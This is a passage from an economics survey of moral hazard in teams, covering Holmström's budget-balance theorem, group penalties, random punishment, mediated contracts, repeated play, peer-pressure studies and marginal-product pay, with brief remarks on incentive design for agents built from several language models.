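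Several outputs, like a ranking, can make efficient effort compatible with a balanced budget. *Joint Production in Teams* gives a condition for teams whose output consists of m separate numbers. If each of the n members chooses a single level of effort, a budget-balanced rule that gets efficient effort generally exists when n/(n − 1) is less than m, and not otherwise. One number is therefore never enough, two are enough for teams of three or more, and a team of two needs three numbers.

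One plausible reading of the condition is that the team must always be able to clear at least one member of blame. If the two outputs are plotted as a point on a plane, the point moves along a curve as one member changes his effort and the others keep theirs fixed. Each member has his own curve. With three members, all three curves pass through the efficient point, but they usually don't all meet anywhere else. So when the outputs miss that point, at least one member could not have caused the miss alone, and the rule can give him the money it takes from the others. With only two members, the curves may well cross a second time, and at that point either member could be to blame.

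The proof uses budget balance in only one step, where the members' combined loss of pay equals ε. If total pay could fall by more than output, the rule could penalize every member enough to keep them to the plan. The theorem assumes budget balance at every output, including those below x*, which would never occur if everyone kept to the plan. A team could therefore avoid the theorem by promising to give up money in circumstances it does not expect, for example through a group penalty that denies everyone pay after a shortfall.

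With only one period, a member can lose no more than that period's pay. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) lists two standard remedies, repeated play and an outsider who rewards or punishes the group. In a lasting team, someone who slacks today may also lose tomorrow's cooperation, and that loss does not have to come out of today's output.

When members choose their efforts simultaneously, one member can cut his effort without changing the others' efforts. Suppose instead that the second member of a pair sees the first member's effort before choosing her own. They agree to split the output equally if it is exactly 2 or exactly 1, and otherwise to give it all to the first member. If his effort is 1, she gets 0.5 whether she matches it (half of 2, less an effort cost of 0.5) or does nothing (half of 1). Assume she matches it. If his effort is any lower, she does better by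 bringing the total to 1 than to 2. Even a slight shortfall by the first member therefore reduces output from 2 to 1, and he cannot gain from it. The pair reaches the efficient outcome with a balanced budget, but only because the second member matches his effort when she is indifferent. If both chose at once, the first member could cut his effort from 1 to 0.9 and take the whole output of 1.9.

When output varies smoothly with effort, any member could have caused a small shortfall. The lifters had only two effort levels each, so the proof does not apply to them directly, but a similar calculation does. When one coasts, the value of the load falls from $120 to $80. To deter both from coasting, a rule must make each lose $25 when this happens, or $50 in total. Under a budget-balanced rule their losses add up to only the missing $40, so no such rule can deter both.

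That result depends on the lifters being identical. Suppose the load is worth $80 when the stronger one coasts and $85 when the weaker one does. The total then shows who coasted, and the rule can cut his pay to $30 and give the rest to his partner. Working would leave him $35 after fatigue, so he works. Legros and Matthews (1993) found that partnerships with a finite number of effort levels can generally reach full efficiency, as can partnerships whose inputs are useful only in fixed proportions.

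### Near efficiency, and chance

Even with smooth output, the theorem rules out only exact efficiency. Legros and Matthews showed that a large class of smooth partnerships can come close to it if one partner takes an inefficient action with a small probability.

In the two-member team, for example, suppose the first partner gives effort 1 on nine days out of ten and does nothing on the tenth, without announcing which day it will be. The second always gives effort 1. The first receives 1 if output is 2 or more and 0.5 if it is at least 1 but less than 2, and the second gets the rest. If output is below 1, which can happen only if the second has eased off, the second pays the first a fine of 5. The second partner is tempted to ease off slightly, because on most days his pay would rise from 1 to nearly 1.5. But on a day when the first does nothing, easing off would bring output below 1, and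 this one-in-ten risk of the fine is enough to deter him. The first partner has no reason to change his pattern either, because he is equally well off working or idling.

The expected surplus is 0.95, compared with 0.75 under equal sharing, and all the output goes to the two partners. Getting closer to 1 would require the first partner to idle less often and the fine to be larger. The second partner never pays the fine, but he must be able to, and Legros and Matthews identify the amount that partners can be liable for as the only limit on how close a team can get to 1. The scheme resembles Rahman's, in which a lifter coasts on secret days to test the foreman, except that here the idle days test a fellow member.

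The model also leaves out luck. Legros and Matsushima (1991) worked out the exact condition under which a partnership with partly random output can be efficient. When each partner's losses are capped, only the average cap affects whether the condition holds. It makes no difference whether two partners can each lose up to 5, or one can lose up to 10 and the other nothing.

### An owner who does no work

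Holmström concluded that firms in which ownership and labour are partly separated have an advantage over partnerships that distribute the output among the people who produce it. The advantage comes from including someone whose effort does not affect the output. The workers' pay can then fall by more than output does, because that person can keep the difference.

The ten equal partners each end up with 0.095 after costs. Suppose that nine of them keep working and each receive the total output minus 8.05. The tenth stops working and takes whatever is left, or makes up the shortage if the nine are owed more than the total output. Each worker now has a marginal share of 1, so each gives effort 1 whatever the others do, and output is 9. Each worker receives 0.95, or 0.45 after the cost of effort, and the tenth partner also gets 0.45, so all ten end up with nearly five times as much as before.

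The budget still balances across the ten partners. The theorem holds because the tenth partner gives no effort, whereas efficiency would require effort 1 from him too. The surplus is therefore 4.5 instead of 5. An outsider with nothing useful to contribute would be a better budget breaker, because the team would lose nothing if he were idle. Holmström noted that separation can also be partial. While output stays at 9, the workers receive 95 per cent of it, and the outsider has a larger claim only if output falls below 9.

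Selling the business to a team of workers does not achieve this because, as Rasmusen points out, the team inherits the problem that its employer had. It works with a single worker, because he becomes the residual claimant and bears the full loss from his own slacking.

Alchian and Demsetz's owner is there to monitor the workers, whereas Holmström's owner needs to know only the team's total output.

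The two owners also have opposite interests. The foreman owed the lifters agreed wages, so he bore every shortfall in output and was $60 worse off when both coasted, which gave him a reason to watch them. The tenth partner gains from a shortfall, because the nine workers' pay falls by more than output does. If one of them does nothing, output falls to 8, the workers' pay drops to slightly below zero, and the tenth partner's income rises from 0.45 to 8.45. The threat of that drop in pay disciplines the workers, but his gain from it would make him a poor monitor.

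Each explanation therefore fits a different kind of owner. A builder who spends the day on site with his crew resembles Alchian and Demsetz's monitor. Shareholders who never visit the company do almost no monitoring, so Holmström's theory accounts for them more easily, although it would also predict that workers' pay falls steeply when the company misses its target.

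## Group penalties and random punishment

When no way of dividing a team's whole output induces efficient effort, Holmström's remedy is to pay each member a fixed amount if output reaches the efficient level x*, and nothing if it falls short. Each amount exceeds the cost of that member's efficient effort, and the amounts add up to x*, so the budget fails to balance only after a shortfall.

In the two-member team, where output is the sum of the efforts and effort a costs a²/2, the target is 2 and each member gets 1 if the team reaches it. If both give effort 1, each has 0.5 left after the cost. A member who gives any less while the other gives 1 loses the whole payment, so his best alternative is to give no effort and end up with 0. Effort 1 from both is therefore an equilibrium.

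No effort at all is also an equilibrium, because a member whose partner does nothing would need effort 2 to reach the target, which would cost him 2 and earn him 1. Any two unequal efforts that add up to 2 form an equilibrium too, provided neither exceeds about 1.41, where the cost of effort uses up the whole payment. At that extreme the harder worker ends up with nothing and his partner with 0.83. The penalty makes the efficient outcome possible, but the members reach it only if they expect it of each other.

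### The outsider's interest in failure

If one member shirks and output is 1.9, the contract requires both members to give all of it up, but they would rather cancel the contract and split the money. If they foresee this, the penalty deters nobody and they are back to sharing the whole output. Holmström's solution was to promise the money to an outsider, who will refuse to renegotiate. Rasmusen remarks that this outside manager is the workers' agent, a true "public servant", rather than their employer.

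The outsider, however, collects 1.9 if output is 1.9 and nothing if it is 2. In *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, Eswaran and Kotwal (1984) argued that he may therefore cheat by secretly offering the second member 1.05 to give effort 0.9. The second member would earn more than before for slightly less work, and the outsider would keep 0.85. The first member would work as agreed and receive nothing. If such side deals are possible, effort 1 from both is no longer an equilibrium. Eswaran and Kotwal used this to explain why active monitoring is more widespread than group penalties, even though a group penalty saves the cost of supervision.

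Hiring a second outsider to guard against the first does not solve the problem, because the second could make a secret deal too. 鵜野 (2024) makes this point in *階層組織の失敗*, a Japanese review of this debate.

The review also describes a bonus plan that the chemical company Du Pont announced for its fibres division in 1988. Employees would get no bonus if profit was 80 per cent of the target or less, and at 150 per cent they would earn 10 per cent more than colleagues in other divisions. A union representative said many employees feared that management would write down assets and wipe out the year's profit. Du Pont kept its own accounts and would keep the money if the division missed its target, so it was in much the same position as Holmström's outsider.

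The plan's second weakness came from the division's size and from chance. If a marketing specialist saved the division $10,000 and half of that went into a bonus pool for its 20,000 employees, she would receive 25 cents. A target strengthens her incentive only if her $10,000 might decide whether the division reaches it. In Holmström's model without chance, each member's effort decides whether the team reaches the target, so the penalty works as well for ten members as for two.

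Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, worked out when the outsider can cheat and designed a payment scheme that removes his incentive to. In the version that 鵜野 recounts, the members also see the output and can dismiss the outsider after a bad result. If output doesn't depend on chance, no member gains by slacking alone, so a shortfall points to a bribe. But dismissal deters the outsider only if his job is worth keeping. In the two-member example he earns nothing when all goes well, so the members would have to pay him a regular fee worth more over time than the 0.85 he could make from a bribe.

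Legros (1989), in *Efficiency and Stability in Partnerships*, doubted that partners would surrender their property to an outsider. The evidence he had, such as a study of law firms, suggested that partners generally share all the profit.

These objections are weaker for a program made of several language models. The developer can withhold a score from every agent without anyone else receiving it, and the agents cannot renegotiate the penalty because code computes the score. However, there is still an equilibrium in which no agent does any work.

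### Punishing by lot

Rasmusen's contracts balance the budget at every output but drop the assumption that members value every dollar equally. The members are risk-averse, so they prefer a certain sum to a gamble with the same average. If output falls short, they draw lots. Under the "scapegoat" contract, one random member loses as much as the contract can take from him, and the others share what he loses, along with the output. Under the "massacre" contract, everyone loses that much except one random member, who takes their losses and the output.

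With two members the contracts are the same. Suppose each member values his first unit of pay in full and every unit beyond it at half, and can lose up to 0.5 of his own money. It is still efficient for both to give effort 1 and receive pay of 1 each. After a shortfall, one of them, chosen at random, pays 0.5, and the other collects that and the output. A member who cheats does best by giving effort 0.25, which is worth 0.41 to him on average, against 0.5 for working properly. The lottery deters him because what he might win is worth less to him than what he might lose.

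The more risk-averse the members are, the less they need to be able to lose. In this example they need to be able to lose 0.125. If each valued units beyond the first at nine-tenths of their full value, the amount would be just over 2. If each valued those units in full, no amount would be enough, as Holmström's theorem implies. Rasmusen proved more generally that an efficient contract with a balanced budget exists if the members are risk-averse enough or have enough to lose.

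The massacre contract is the stronger of the two. With three members who have the same tastes and can each lose 1, and a target of 3, working properly is again worth 0.5. The best way of cheating is worth 0.51 under the scapegoat contract, so that contract just fails, but only 0.18 under the massacre contract. For any output, the average payment is the same under both contracts, but the massacre contract spreads the payments further apart, which risk-averse people dislike. Rasmusen showed that, when the members are identical, the massacre contract achieves efficiency whenever any budget-balanced contract can.

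That ranking depends on output never being low when everyone has worked. If bad luck sometimes lowered output, the massacre would impose heavier accidental punishments than the scapegoat contract, and Rasmusen thought the massacre's advantage might well disappear. Like Holmström's penalty, his contracts can have inefficient equilibria.

Nobody outside the team gains from a shortfall, so the bribery problem does not arise. Renegotiation is still a danger, because once the members see a low output, they would all prefer to cancel the lottery and split the money. They can avoid this by drawing lots immediately and automatically, since the winner will then refuse to reopen the contract. If output becomes visible only some time after the work, they can draw lots after the work but before they see the output. Anyone who objects must have shirked, because the lottery does no harm to a team that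 has reached its target. As a source of random numbers, Rasmusen mentions the stock-market results in the *Wall Street Journal*, which electrical manufacturers considered using to assign bids while they were fixing prices, though they rejected the plan.

How well random punishment works on the parts of an agent depends largely on their preferences. A part that maximises its expected score is indifferent between a lottery and a certain score equal to the lottery's average, so randomising punishment gives a designer no extra influence over it.

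### Efforts that are useless alone

The theorem also assumes that output responds smoothly to each member's effort. Legros and Matthews showed that some partnerships where it doesn't can reach full efficiency with an ordinary split. Two people carrying a sofa, one at each end, are a rough example, because the sofa rises only as far as its lower end.

Suppose output equals the smaller of two partners' efforts, and effort a again costs a²/2. If both give effort a, output is a and the total cost is a², so the surplus a − a² is greatest at effort 1/2. Under equal shares, a partner who cuts his effort below 1/2 loses half a unit of pay for each unit he cuts and saves less than half a unit of cost. If he raises it above 1/2, his cost rises but output doesn't. The surplus-maximizing effort of 1/2 from both is therefore an equilibrium.

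In the proof of the theorem, an output shortfall of ε must reduce each member's pay by about ε, because each member would save about that much by causing the shortfall alone. Here each partner saves only about ε/2, so the pay cuts needed to deter both add up to about ε, which is the amount by which total pay falls under a balanced budget. Every lower level of common effort, including zero, is also an equilibrium, since neither partner gains by working harder than the other.

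### Idle days and large fines

With smooth output, the pair in the earlier example came close to efficiency because one partner secretly idled one day in ten and the threat of a fine kept the other working. The fine has to grow quickly as the idle days become rarer.

| How often the first partner idles | Expected surplus | The fine must exceed about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 10 | 0.95 | 4 |
| 1 day in 100 | 0.995 | 49 |
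| 1 day in 1,000 | 0.9995 | 499 |

The second partner earns 1 on an ordinary day, so the last fine is more than a year's pay. Partners with modest savings may be unable to pay a fine that large, so the outcome they can reach may not be very close to efficient.

Legros's thesis contains an earlier version in which both partners vary their efforts. The first usually gives effort 1 and occasionally 0, and the second usually gives effort 1 and occasionally 2. If output falls below 1, the second partner must have given less effort than he should. If it rises above 3, the first must have given more. Large fines at these extremes confine each partner to two levels of effort, and a sharing rule that only has to cover those levels is much easier to find.

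A partner who is equally well off working or idling has no reason to idle at exactly the right rate, but if he stopped idling, the other would start to ease off. Legros suggested two interpretations. The probabilities may describe each partner's beliefs about the other rather than a deliberate lottery, or the partners may agree on a device that draws the efforts at random and privately tells each of them what to do.

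### Secret instructions

In *Mediated Partnerships*, Rahman and Obara (2010) gave such a device, which they called a mediator, a larger role by letting pay depend on its instructions as well as on output. This dropped the premise that a contract can use only output.

*Secret Contracts for Efficient Partnerships*, a working paper by Obara and Rahman (2006), has a clear example. Each of n members either works, at a cost of c, or shirks. The result is either good or bad, and the probability P of a good result rises with the number who work. Roy Radner and colleagues had already shown that such a team cannot get even close to efficiency using payments between members that depend only on the result.

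On most days the mediator tells everyone to work, and no money changes hands. With a small probability ε he instead picks one member at random and secretly tells that member to shirk. If the result is good, this "secret principal" pays k to each of the others, and if it is bad he pays nothing. The others will work if

(ε(n − 1)/n) · [P(n − 1) − P(n − 2)] · k ≥ c.

The first factor is roughly the chance that somebody else is the secret principal, and the second is how much one member's work then raises the chance of a good result.

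Suppose there are five members, the mediator picks a secret principal one day in ten, each worker adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, and working costs 0.4. Then k must be 50, and the secret principal pays out 200 after a good result. He willingly follows the instruction to shirk, because working would make that payment more likely. If the mediator picked someone only one day in a hundred, k would have to be 500. As with the idle days, efficiency improves only as the sums at risk grow. The members pay only each other, so the team needs no outsider to hold the money.

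Rahman and Obara's general condition is that a profitable departure from the plan must be attributable. The evidence must show that someone is innocent, so that this person can receive the money that the others lose, but as with a team that has several outputs, it need not identify the culprit. It has to show this only under some pattern of behaviour in the group, and the mediator can use different patterns to expose different kinds of cheating. Holmström's outsider is a special case, since someone who contributes no effort is always innocent.

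The scheme works only if the instructions stay secret. If the five members shared their instructions and found that the mediator had told all of them to work, they would know that no payment depended on that day's result, and they could all shirk. Obara and Rahman acknowledged this collusion problem but did not solve it. In an agent made of language models, a developer can easily send each model a private instruction, but models that share a message history may reveal their instructions to each other.

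### When the designer does not know the options

So far the designer has known what the members can do and what their effort costs them. The group penalty depends heavily on this knowledge. If effort in the two-member team cost more than twice what the designer believed, effort 1 would cost a member more than his payment of 1, and nobody would work. Under equal shares, both members would still put in some effort.

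Dai and Toikka (2017) model this kind of ignorance in *Robust Incentives for Teams*. The members know every action available to them, but the designer knows only some of these actions. He judges a contract by the result it guarantees whatever other actions the members have, assuming that they settle on the best equilibrium. Pay cannot be negative, which rules out fines.

The first example is a contest in which two workers compete for a bonus that goes to whoever produces more. The designer knows the workers can win by working hard, but each may also have an effortless way to win at the other's expense, such as stealing the other's output or claiming credit for it. If both do this, they produce nothing. That is the only equilibrium, so the contest guarantees the designer nothing.

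Dai and Toikka showed that the same danger exists whenever a contract makes two members disagree about which outcomes are better. The designer does at least as well with a contract under which the members' pay always rises and falls together. If the members must also share the whole output, such a contract must give each of them a fixed percentage of it. Some such split therefore provides the best guarantee, even if the designer could measure individual performance.

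In the two-member team, suppose the designer knows that each member can give effort 0, 0.5 or 1, but not whether they have other options. Equal shares yield a surplus of 0.75 if there are no other options and guarantee at least 0.5 if there are. The guarantee is lower because members may have shortcuts that take little effort, and each is tempted to use them because the other bears half of the lost output.

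When idleness costs nothing, there is a useful guarantee only if the members have some known way of producing more than (√c₁ + … + √cₙ)², where cᵢ is the cost to member i. Two members whose work costs 1 each must be able to produce more than 4, although anything above 2 would cover their costs. Ten such members must be able to produce more than 100.

This argument for fixed shares depends on how seriously the designer takes the worst case. If he is confident that nobody can steal or sabotage, he may still prefer a contest or a group penalty. He could also ask the members, who know what their options are. Dai and Toikka point out that there is an equilibrium in which all the members report truthfully, and the designer could then choose a contract as if he had known the options himself. Dai and Toikka did not work out what would happen if he could not count on that equilibrium.

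## Repeated play and members who watch each other

Holmström's theorem covers a single period of work. When a team works together repeatedly, the threat of losing future cooperation after a shortfall can replace the threat of losing money to a budget breaker.

### How patient the members must be

In the earlier example, n members share output equally, output is the sum of their efforts, and effort a costs a member a²/2. In a single period each member gives effort 1/n, although efficiency requires effort 1. Suppose they repeat the work with no fixed end and see total output after every period. They agree that everyone will give effort 1 as long as output has never fallen short of n, and that after any shortfall everyone will give 1/n in every later period.

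Whether they keep to this depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of one unit received next period. A member who thinks the team may break up has a lower discount factor, because next period's unit may never arrive.

A member who slacks does best to cut his effort to 1/n. This saves him more in effort cost than he loses in pay, and the difference is G = ½(1 − 1/n)². From the next period, the other n − 1 members make the same cut. His share of the output lost through their cuts is (1 − 1/n)², or 2G, per period. He still gains G from his own lower effort, so in every later period he is worse off by G than if everyone had kept working.

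Slacking therefore gains him G once and costs him G in every period afterwards. Today those losses are worth

G(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = Gδ/(1 − δ).

This is at least as large as G if δ is at least 1/2. Because G cancels, the threshold is the same for every team size. G is 0.125 in a team of two and 0.405 in a team of ten, so the gain from slacking is larger in the larger team, but the loss grows in the same proportion. The threshold of 1/2 depends on the quadratic cost of effort.

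Less patient teams, with δ below 1/2, can still use the same threat to sustain an effort of 1/n + 2δ(1 − 1/n), short of the efficient level. Ten members with a discount factor of 1/4 can each sustain an effort of 0.55. Their total surplus is then about 4, compared with 0.95 if they worked together only once and 5 at full efficiency.

The members always share exactly what they make, so the budget balances in every period. They punish a shortfall by producing less afterwards, so no outsider profits from it, whereas an outsider would under a one-period group penalty. Renegotiation is still a danger, since after a shortfall everyone would rather resume cooperating than carry out the punishment. The agreement also fails if everyone knows which period is the last. Nobody has a reason to work in that period, so slacking in the one before can't be punished, and the same reasoning applies to every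 earlier period.

When members make mistakes, larger teams fall short more often. If each member slips by accident once in a thousand periods, a pair has a shortfall about once in 500 periods, and a team of 100 has one about every ten. An agreement under which any shortfall ends cooperation permanently would not last long in the larger team.

The parts of an agent would also have to persist and remember. A person's wish for sleep, for example, will still be there next month. Language models that a program starts afresh for each task, with no record of earlier tasks, can't punish each other for what happened last time, and their discount factor is in effect zero.

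### When bad luck looks like slacking

In that example the members never have to carry out the threat, because output falls short only if somebody slacks. If bad luck can also lower output, the team will sometimes punish itself even when everyone has worked.

Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, considered two partners whose project either succeeds or fails. The chance of success is the sum of their efforts, up to a maximum of 1. Success is worth 1 to each partner, and effort a costs qa², where a higher q makes work more tiring. The partners see whether the project succeeded, but not each other's effort. These are the outcomes for q = 2.8, the value in their diagram:

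| | Effort of each partner | Chance of success | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-period equilibrium | 0.18 | 36% | 0.27 |
| Best repeated equilibrium | 0.50 | 100% | 0.30 |
| Efficient equal efforts | 0.36 | 71% | 0.36 |

In the best repeated equilibrium, the partners work harder than is efficient. Each gives effort 1/2, which guarantees success, so a failure shows that someone slacked. After a failure, both return to the single-period effort forever. This equilibrium requires a discount factor of about 0.98. A higher discount factor does not help, because no equilibrium gives the partners an average payoff above 1 − q/4, which is 0.30 here. If q is 3 or more, repetition does not raise their payoff.

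To see why patience does not help, suppose both partners give effort a. A partner who works slightly less saves 2qa in cost for each unit of effort he cuts and loses 1 in expected payoff today. To deter him, a failure has to cost him 2qa − 1 in future payoffs. Failures happen with probability 1 − 2a even if nobody slacks, so the most each partner can average is

2a − qa² − (1 − 2a)(2qa − 1).

The discount factor has dropped out. If the partners are more patient, a smaller loss in each future period is enough to deter them, but the total value of the loss must still be 2qa − 1, and bad luck triggers it just as often. At the efficient effort with q = 2.8, accidental punishment would take 0.29 of each partner's 0.36 a period, leaving them worse off than if they didn't cooperate.

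Radner and colleagues contrast this with an employer and one worker whose effort is hidden. The employer can reward the worker after a good result and take the reward back after a bad one, so a patient pair can come close to efficiency. When both partners' efforts are hidden, both must be rewarded after a good result. This requires room to give both of them more than their average payoff, so that average has to stay below the efficient level.

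In a companion article, *Repeated Partnership Games with Imperfect Monitoring and No Discounting*, Radner (1986) found that partners can be efficient if they do not discount the future and care only about their long-run average payoff. Any finite period of punishment then leaves their payoffs unchanged, because it has no effect on an average over infinitely many periods. Real partners presumably discount the future at least a little.

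### Telling one partner's slacking from another's

Part of the partners' difficulty is that they see only success or failure. If either of them slacks, success becomes less likely, but they can't tell from the result which one slacked. They could punish one partner after a failure and reward the other, but then the rewarded partner would gain from failures.

*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) gives conditions under which patient players can avoid this loss. The central condition is that, for some patterns of behaviour, no deviation by one player changes the probabilities of the visible outcomes in the same way as a deviation by another. If this holds and the players discount the future little enough, an equilibrium can give them any feasible payoffs that leave each with at least what he could secure alone. The blog post *Folk theorems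 by FLM (1994)* (2005) distinguishes this condition from a more basic one, that the outcomes make it possible to tell one player's different actions apart.

Suppose one partner builds furniture and the other finishes it. If the builder slacks, the work is more likely to be late, and if the finisher slacks, it is more likely to be scratched. Each kind of failure happens 10 per cent of the time through bad luck alone. Slacking saves a partner 1 in effort but raises the chance of that partner's kind of failure to 30 per cent. A rule that the builder pays the finisher 5 for late work, and the finisher pays the builder 5 for scratches, is just enough to deter both. Bad luck still triggers payments, but no money is lost because it stays in the partnership. In a long relationship, a partner could pay by taking a smaller share of the next job.

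The condition fails in the running example if chance affects output, because a cut of 0.1 in effort has the same effect on total output whoever makes it. The loss from accidental punishment then depends on how much more often the results that trigger punishment occur when someone slacks than when everyone works hard. So a disaster that almost never happens to a hard-working team is a much better trigger than a slightly disappointing month.

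### Peer pressure

Team members often have better evidence than the total. Unlike a hired monitor, the two lifters are already standing next to each other. Kandel and Lazear (1992), in *Peer Pressure and Partnerships*, modelled what members can do with such evidence by adding a term to the usual payoff. In a team that shares output equally, member i chooses effort aᵢ to maximize

x(a)/n − vᵢ(aᵢ) − P(aᵢ, …),

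where P is the discomfort that peer pressure causes. P can also depend on the other members' efforts and on what they do to watch or scold each other. If working harder reduces the discomfort, member i works harder than his share of the output alone would make him. The pressure may be guilt, which a person feels even if nobody is looking, or shame, which requires someone to see him.

In the running example, suppose a member who gives effort a feels discomfort of γ(1 − a), where γ measures the strength of the pressure. His best effort is then 1/n + γ, up to 1. With ten members and γ = 0.5, each gives 0.6 instead of 0.1, and his payoff before discomfort rises from 0.095 to 0.42. Subtracting the discomfort of 0.2 leaves him with 0.22. At γ = 0.9, everyone gives effort 1, feels no discomfort, and gets 0.5. Moderate pressure therefore raises output, but the discomfort it causes cancels much of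 the gain in payoff.

### Who does the punishing

A member who scolds a colleague spends time and may lose a friend, while everyone shares the benefit. In the team of ten, persuading one idle member to raise his effort from 0.1 to 1 adds 0.9 to output, of which the persuader gets 0.09. If the conversation costs the persuader more than that, he would rather leave it to somebody else, even though the team as a whole would gain 0.405 after subtracting the idle member's extra cost of effort. People can therefore free ride on punishment too, which is known as the second-order free-rider problem.

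Profit-sharing gives members a small stake in each other's effort, which a fixed salary does not. Arya, Fellingham and Glover argued in *Teams, Repeated Tasks, and Implicit Incentives* that tying each manager's pay to the group's performance gives managers both a reason to monitor each other and a way to punish each other.

Che and Yoo (2001), in *Optimal Incentives for Teams*, analysed how an employer can exploit this when workers stay together for a long time. Suppose each of two workers succeeds 80 per cent of the time if he works and 40 per cent if he shirks, and working costs him 1. The employer sees only the results, the workers see each other's effort, and nobody can be fined. If the employer pays each worker for his own successes, the bonus must be 2.5 to make him work, which costs her 2 per worker on average. If she pays each worker a bonus only when both succeed, and they work together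 only once, the bonus must be 3.125 and the average cost is the same.

If the workers expect to stay together and have a discount factor of 0.9, a joint bonus of about 2.16 is enough to keep both working, and the average cost falls to about 1.38. Each worker expects that if he shirks, his colleague will shirk in return. This punishment is in the colleague's own interest, because once he expects the other to shirk, working would raise his expected bonus by only about 0.35, which is less than his effort cost of 1.

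Che and Yoo's result matters most when luck affects both workers together, as a recession affects two salespeople. In a single period, the employer would do better to reward each worker for outperforming the other, because the comparison cancels out the shared luck. If the workers interact repeatedly and are patient enough, however, joint pay is better even though it doesn't cancel out that luck.

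### Punishing free riders at one's own expense

Without such contracts, a purely self-interested person would not pay to punish a stranger. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) tested whether people do.

In one experiment, 112 students at the University of Zurich played in anonymous groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a joint project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so it was worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the person who contributed it. Each student earned 32 tokens if all four contributed everything and 20 if nobody contributed.

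Everyone played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, in an order that varied between sessions. In the rounds with punishment, students saw what each member had contributed and could then assign punishment points. One point cost the punisher 1 token and cut the target's earnings for the round by 10 per cent. Further points cost progressively more, and ten points cost 30 tokens in total. Some groups stayed together throughout, while others changed members at random every round.

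| Average contribution out of 20 | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same four members | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Members change every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Group members could make free riding less profitable than contributing at little cost to themselves. One free rider among three full contributors earned 44 tokens before punishment, compared with 32 if he had contributed fully. If each of the others spent 1 token to give him one punishment point, his earnings fell to 30.8.

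The further a student's contribution fell below the others' average, the more punishment points he received. In the stable groups, a student who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others received an average of 6.8 points. Students paid to punish even when the groups kept changing and any improvement would mostly benefit strangers. In a longer draft of the paper, Fehr and Gächter (1999) reported that free riding made contributors angry, and that larger departures from the group's standard provoked stronger feelings.

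Punishment used up a lot of tokens, so at first groups earned less when they could punish than when they couldn't. The stable groups earned more when they could punish from the fourth round on, and about 20 per cent more by the last. The changing groups did so only in the last two rounds. Some students also punished people who had contributed more than average, possibly as revenge for earlier punishment.

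The experiment is strong evidence that many people will pay to punish free riders. It gives little evidence about whether a team can identify them, because the computer listed everyone's exact contribution. Anger motivated the punishment, and parts of an agent that care only about their own payoffs would lack that motive.

### Cashiers and their lines of sight

Mas and Moretti (2009), in *Peers at Work*, studied cashiers at a large supermarket chain, where scanner records showed how fast each person worked. When a fast colleague arrived, the others sped up, although they could have free ridden by working slowly and leaving more customers to the rest. The Wilson Quarterly (2009) reported that adding one very fast cashier raised the speed of the whole group by 1 per cent, and that the fastest cashiers did not slow down beside slower ones. The best cashiers scanned 30 per cent more items than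 the slowest.

A cashier worked faster when fast colleagues were facing him, but not when he was facing them and they could not see him. This fits social pressure much better than learning or inspiration, which should have depended on the colleagues he could see. Cashiers also responded more to colleagues whose shifts often overlapped with their own, as one would expect if part of the pressure came from having to work with the same people again.

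Being seen has had similar effects elsewhere. Smith School of Business' *How Peer Pressure Does the Manager's Dirty Work* describes a study of a call centre where workers took 7 per cent more calls when the desks on both sides of them were occupied. Professional golfers are a counterexample. Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo (2009), in *Peer Effects in the Workplace*, used the random grouping of players in tournaments and suggested that professional experience may teach people not to be affected by social forces. Also, unlike a cashier's coworkers, a golfer's partners do not have to do the work he leaves undone.

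### When mutual monitoring fails

Members of a large group have less reason and less opportunity to watch each other. Under equal sharing, a member who gets an idle colleague to work gains 0.25 in a team of two, 0.09 in a team of ten and about 0.01 in a team of 100. The supermarket results suggest that workers feel pressure only from colleagues who can see them, so a large firm may have peer pressure within each shift or office but very little between them.

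Members who can punish each other can also agree to cheat whoever pays them. Suppose the employer in the earlier example rewards a worker only when he succeeds and his colleague fails. Each worker then earns the reward 16 per cent of the time if both work and 24 per cent of the time if both shirk, and shirking also saves them the effort. Two workers who expect to remain colleagues therefore have good reason to shirk together and to punish whichever of them works. Fehr and Gächter mention workers on piece rates who punished colleagues for violating the group's production quotas. Such quotas can cap output, in which case peer pressure reduces effort.

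Peers also have to be able to judge each other's work. Kandel and Lazear used their theory to explain why partnerships are common among people in similar occupations. A lawyer can probably tell whether another lawyer prepared a case carefully, but she would have more trouble judging the firm's accountant.

Colleagues who see each other's effort perfectly may still not know how hard that effort is for each of them. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* gives the example of professional cyclists, who know far more about their own fitness on a given day than their teammates do. If a team excuses any rider who says he is exhausted, everyone has a reason to say so, but if it excuses nobody, exhausted riders wear themselves out further. When members privately know only how useful their effort would be, a sufficiently patient team can still be efficient, with some members taking shares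 of the output and paying the others bonuses in proportion to those shares. When they privately know how hard their effort is for them, repeated play is not enough. Each member must then be a residual claimant to have a reason both to tell the truth and to work, so the team needs a budget breaker again.

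## Marginal-product pay and the division of joint output

Team members who can see exactly what each of them did still have to decide how much of the output each contribution is worth. In the 1890s several economists thought the general answer was to pay every input its marginal product. In *The Distribution of Wealth*, first published in 1899, Clark (1908) claimed that a natural law governs incomes and that, without friction, it would give each worker and owner of capital the wealth they create. According to Fiorito and Vatiero, Clark also thought this was ethically right, because he took an input's marginal product under perfect competition to measure its contribution to society.

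If every input receives its marginal product, the payments might exceed the output or fall short of it. The English economist Philip Wicksteed addressed this problem in an 1894 essay.

### When the payments add up

Suppose that output P depends on the amounts A, B, C and so on of several inputs, and that multiplying all the inputs by any number k multiplies output by k too. Economists call this property constant returns to scale. A theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler then gives

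P = A · ∂P/∂A + B · ∂P/∂B + C · ∂P/∂C + …

Each term on the right is the amount of an input times its marginal product, so paying every unit its marginal product uses up the output exactly. If every input increases by 1 per cent, output rises by 1 per cent of P, because returns are constant. The rise also equals 1 per cent of each input times its marginal product, summed over all inputs, so the terms on the right must add up to P.

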